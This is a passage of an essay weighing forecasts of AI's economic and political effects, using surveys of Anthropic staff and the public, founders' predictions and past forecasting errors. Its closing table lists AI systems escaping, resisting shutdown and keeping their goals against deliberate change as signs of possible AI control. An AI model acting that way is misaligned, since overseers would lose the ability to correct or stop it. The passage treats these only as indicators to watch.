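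Anthropic put similar questions to its own staff and to nearly 11,000 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the growth rates that Anthropic's economic model produces from each person's answers. The median for 2030 is 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Nobody in the survey had to defend these rates, and many members of the public might be surprised that their answers implied growth of more than 5%.

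| Who answered | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | When will AGI exist, if before 2100? | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Karger and colleagues' economists | How fast will the US economy grow in 2045–2049, if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030? | 3.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues' AI experts | The same | 5.3% a year |
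| American adults | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% said yes |
| Anthropic staff | The same | 91% said yes |

Karger and colleagues found that experts differ mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy. But in Anthropic's survey, the gap came mostly from what people thought AI could do, above all how much time it would save. Both findings could be true, because economists may largely agree about the technology and disagree about bottlenecks, while most of the public has never watched an AI agent do a day's work.

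Company founders give the earliest dates. AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* lists several predictions that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in May 2026. He expected AI to help make a Nobel Prize-winning discovery within 12 months, companies run entirely by AI to earn millions of dollars within 18 months, two-legged robots to help tradespeople within two years, and AI to be able to design its own successors by the end of 2028. The predictions about companies and robots will be easy to check, but the one about the Nobel Prize won't be, because committees often wait decades to reward a discovery and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

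Clark also described how American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, which he called outlandish. Growing from roughly $32 trillion in 2026 to that level would take about 8% a year including inflation, well short of explosive growth. Fortune (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject any forecast of double-digit growth in the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year, close to what Anthropic staff's answers imply for 2030.

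### Forecasts that failed in both directions

People have long predicted the end of human work. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists, though many now use AI to help read scans.

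Other forecasters have been too cautious. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs for the board game Go, guessed that it might take ten years for a machine to beat the top players, but it took two. In 2021 forecasters predicted that the best AI would score about 13% on a set of difficult mathematics problems a year later, but it scored about 50%.

It happened again in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours.

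The forecasts that proved too cautious were about scores in a game or on a test, while those that proved too bold were about machines replacing people in whole jobs, which include many tasks that no test covers. This pattern is a reason to take rapid progress on AI tests seriously but to be more skeptical of predicted dates for AI's effects on work. However, these are a few memorable cases, and a forecaster could find others that fit the pattern less well.

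Kokotajlo's own record is similar. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that the technical predictions had held up, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture had not. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that reason in writing and then work as agents. The claim about control depends on how governments, armies and rivals behave as well as on how capable AI becomes, so his record justifies some trust in his forecasts about the technology, but less in his forecasts about who will control the world.

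Forecasters also change their minds. FutureSearch found that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for advanced AI later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. That is reasonable if the evidence changed, but a date that moves by years within months is too uncertain to plan around. Groups of forecasters do better than most individuals. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed a consistent bias in some highly consequential areas. Those forecasts covered periods ranging from hours to years, so the result is little help in judging a forecast for 2050.

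### What forecasters stand to gain

Anthropic's staff, like the company heads who issue warnings, gain when people believe that AI will soon be very powerful. Many of them probably joined the company because they already believed it. But they also use the newest models every day. Of the staff who use AI at work, 59% reported that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans who use it at work. The staff may be exaggerating, or they may have better tools, more practice and work that suits AI unusually well. Their interest in the claim is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

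People at Anthropic do not all make forecasts that would suit the company. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. McCrory, who works for him, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Charles Jones, who developed the weak-links objection to explosive growth, co-wrote both Anthropic's survey and its economic scenarios.

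Skeptics have interests too. An economist who has argued for years that AI's effects will be small would be embarrassed to be wrong, and a manager whose firm has been slow to adopt AI may prefer to hear that there is no hurry. The survey by Karger and colleagues produced forecasts of quite ordinary growth, even though Open Philanthropy, which has long warned about AI's dangers, paid for it.

A person's record of past forecasts is a better guide than their motives, but only people who make specific predictions have one. FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't make such predictions, and that those who do rarely update them. Clark's dated predictions, even if they all turn out to be wrong, are more useful than Wang's announcement that superintelligence is arriving.

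### What to watch for

The thresholds in the table are matters of judgement, and no single observation would settle a claim. Most of the observations about size and control could come within ten years. Observations about permanence would take longer, and even they would cover decades of stability rather than millions of years.

| Claim | What to watch | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
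|---|---|---|---|
| Size | American output per hour | Growth above 4% a year for five years, not counting a recovery from a recession | Growth still near 2% in 2035, although AI can cheaply do most office work |
| Size | Physical work | Robots work unsupervised in ordinary homes and hospitals for less than a person's wage | Robots still need a person beside them in 2035 |
| Size | AI research | Each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last, without a faster supply of chips | Doublings take longer even as AI does most of the research |
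| Size | Long-term real interest rates | A rise to 5% or more that government debt and inflation policy cannot explain | Rates stay low after investors have seen AI do most paid work (weak evidence) |
| Control | The gap between the leader and its rivals | A lead of two years, or of six months while AI research goes ten times as fast | Rivals keep catching up within months |
| Control | AI systems that escape | One keeps running for months while people try to shut it down | Independent testers repeatedly fail to make the newest models escape or resist shutdown |
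| Control | Nuclear deterrence | One state becomes able to find and disable nearly all of a rival's weapons | Submarines and mobile missiles stay hidden despite much better AI |
| Control | Command of armies and police | AI forces obey one person or a small group, with no independent check | Several institutions can each inspect the systems and block an order |
| Permanence | The goals of AI systems | They stay the same through years of learning and deliberate attempts to change them | They drift, or copies of one system begin to disagree |
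| Permanence | Dictatorships that rely on AI | They survive splits among insiders and the death of a ruler far more often than others | They fall about as often as others |
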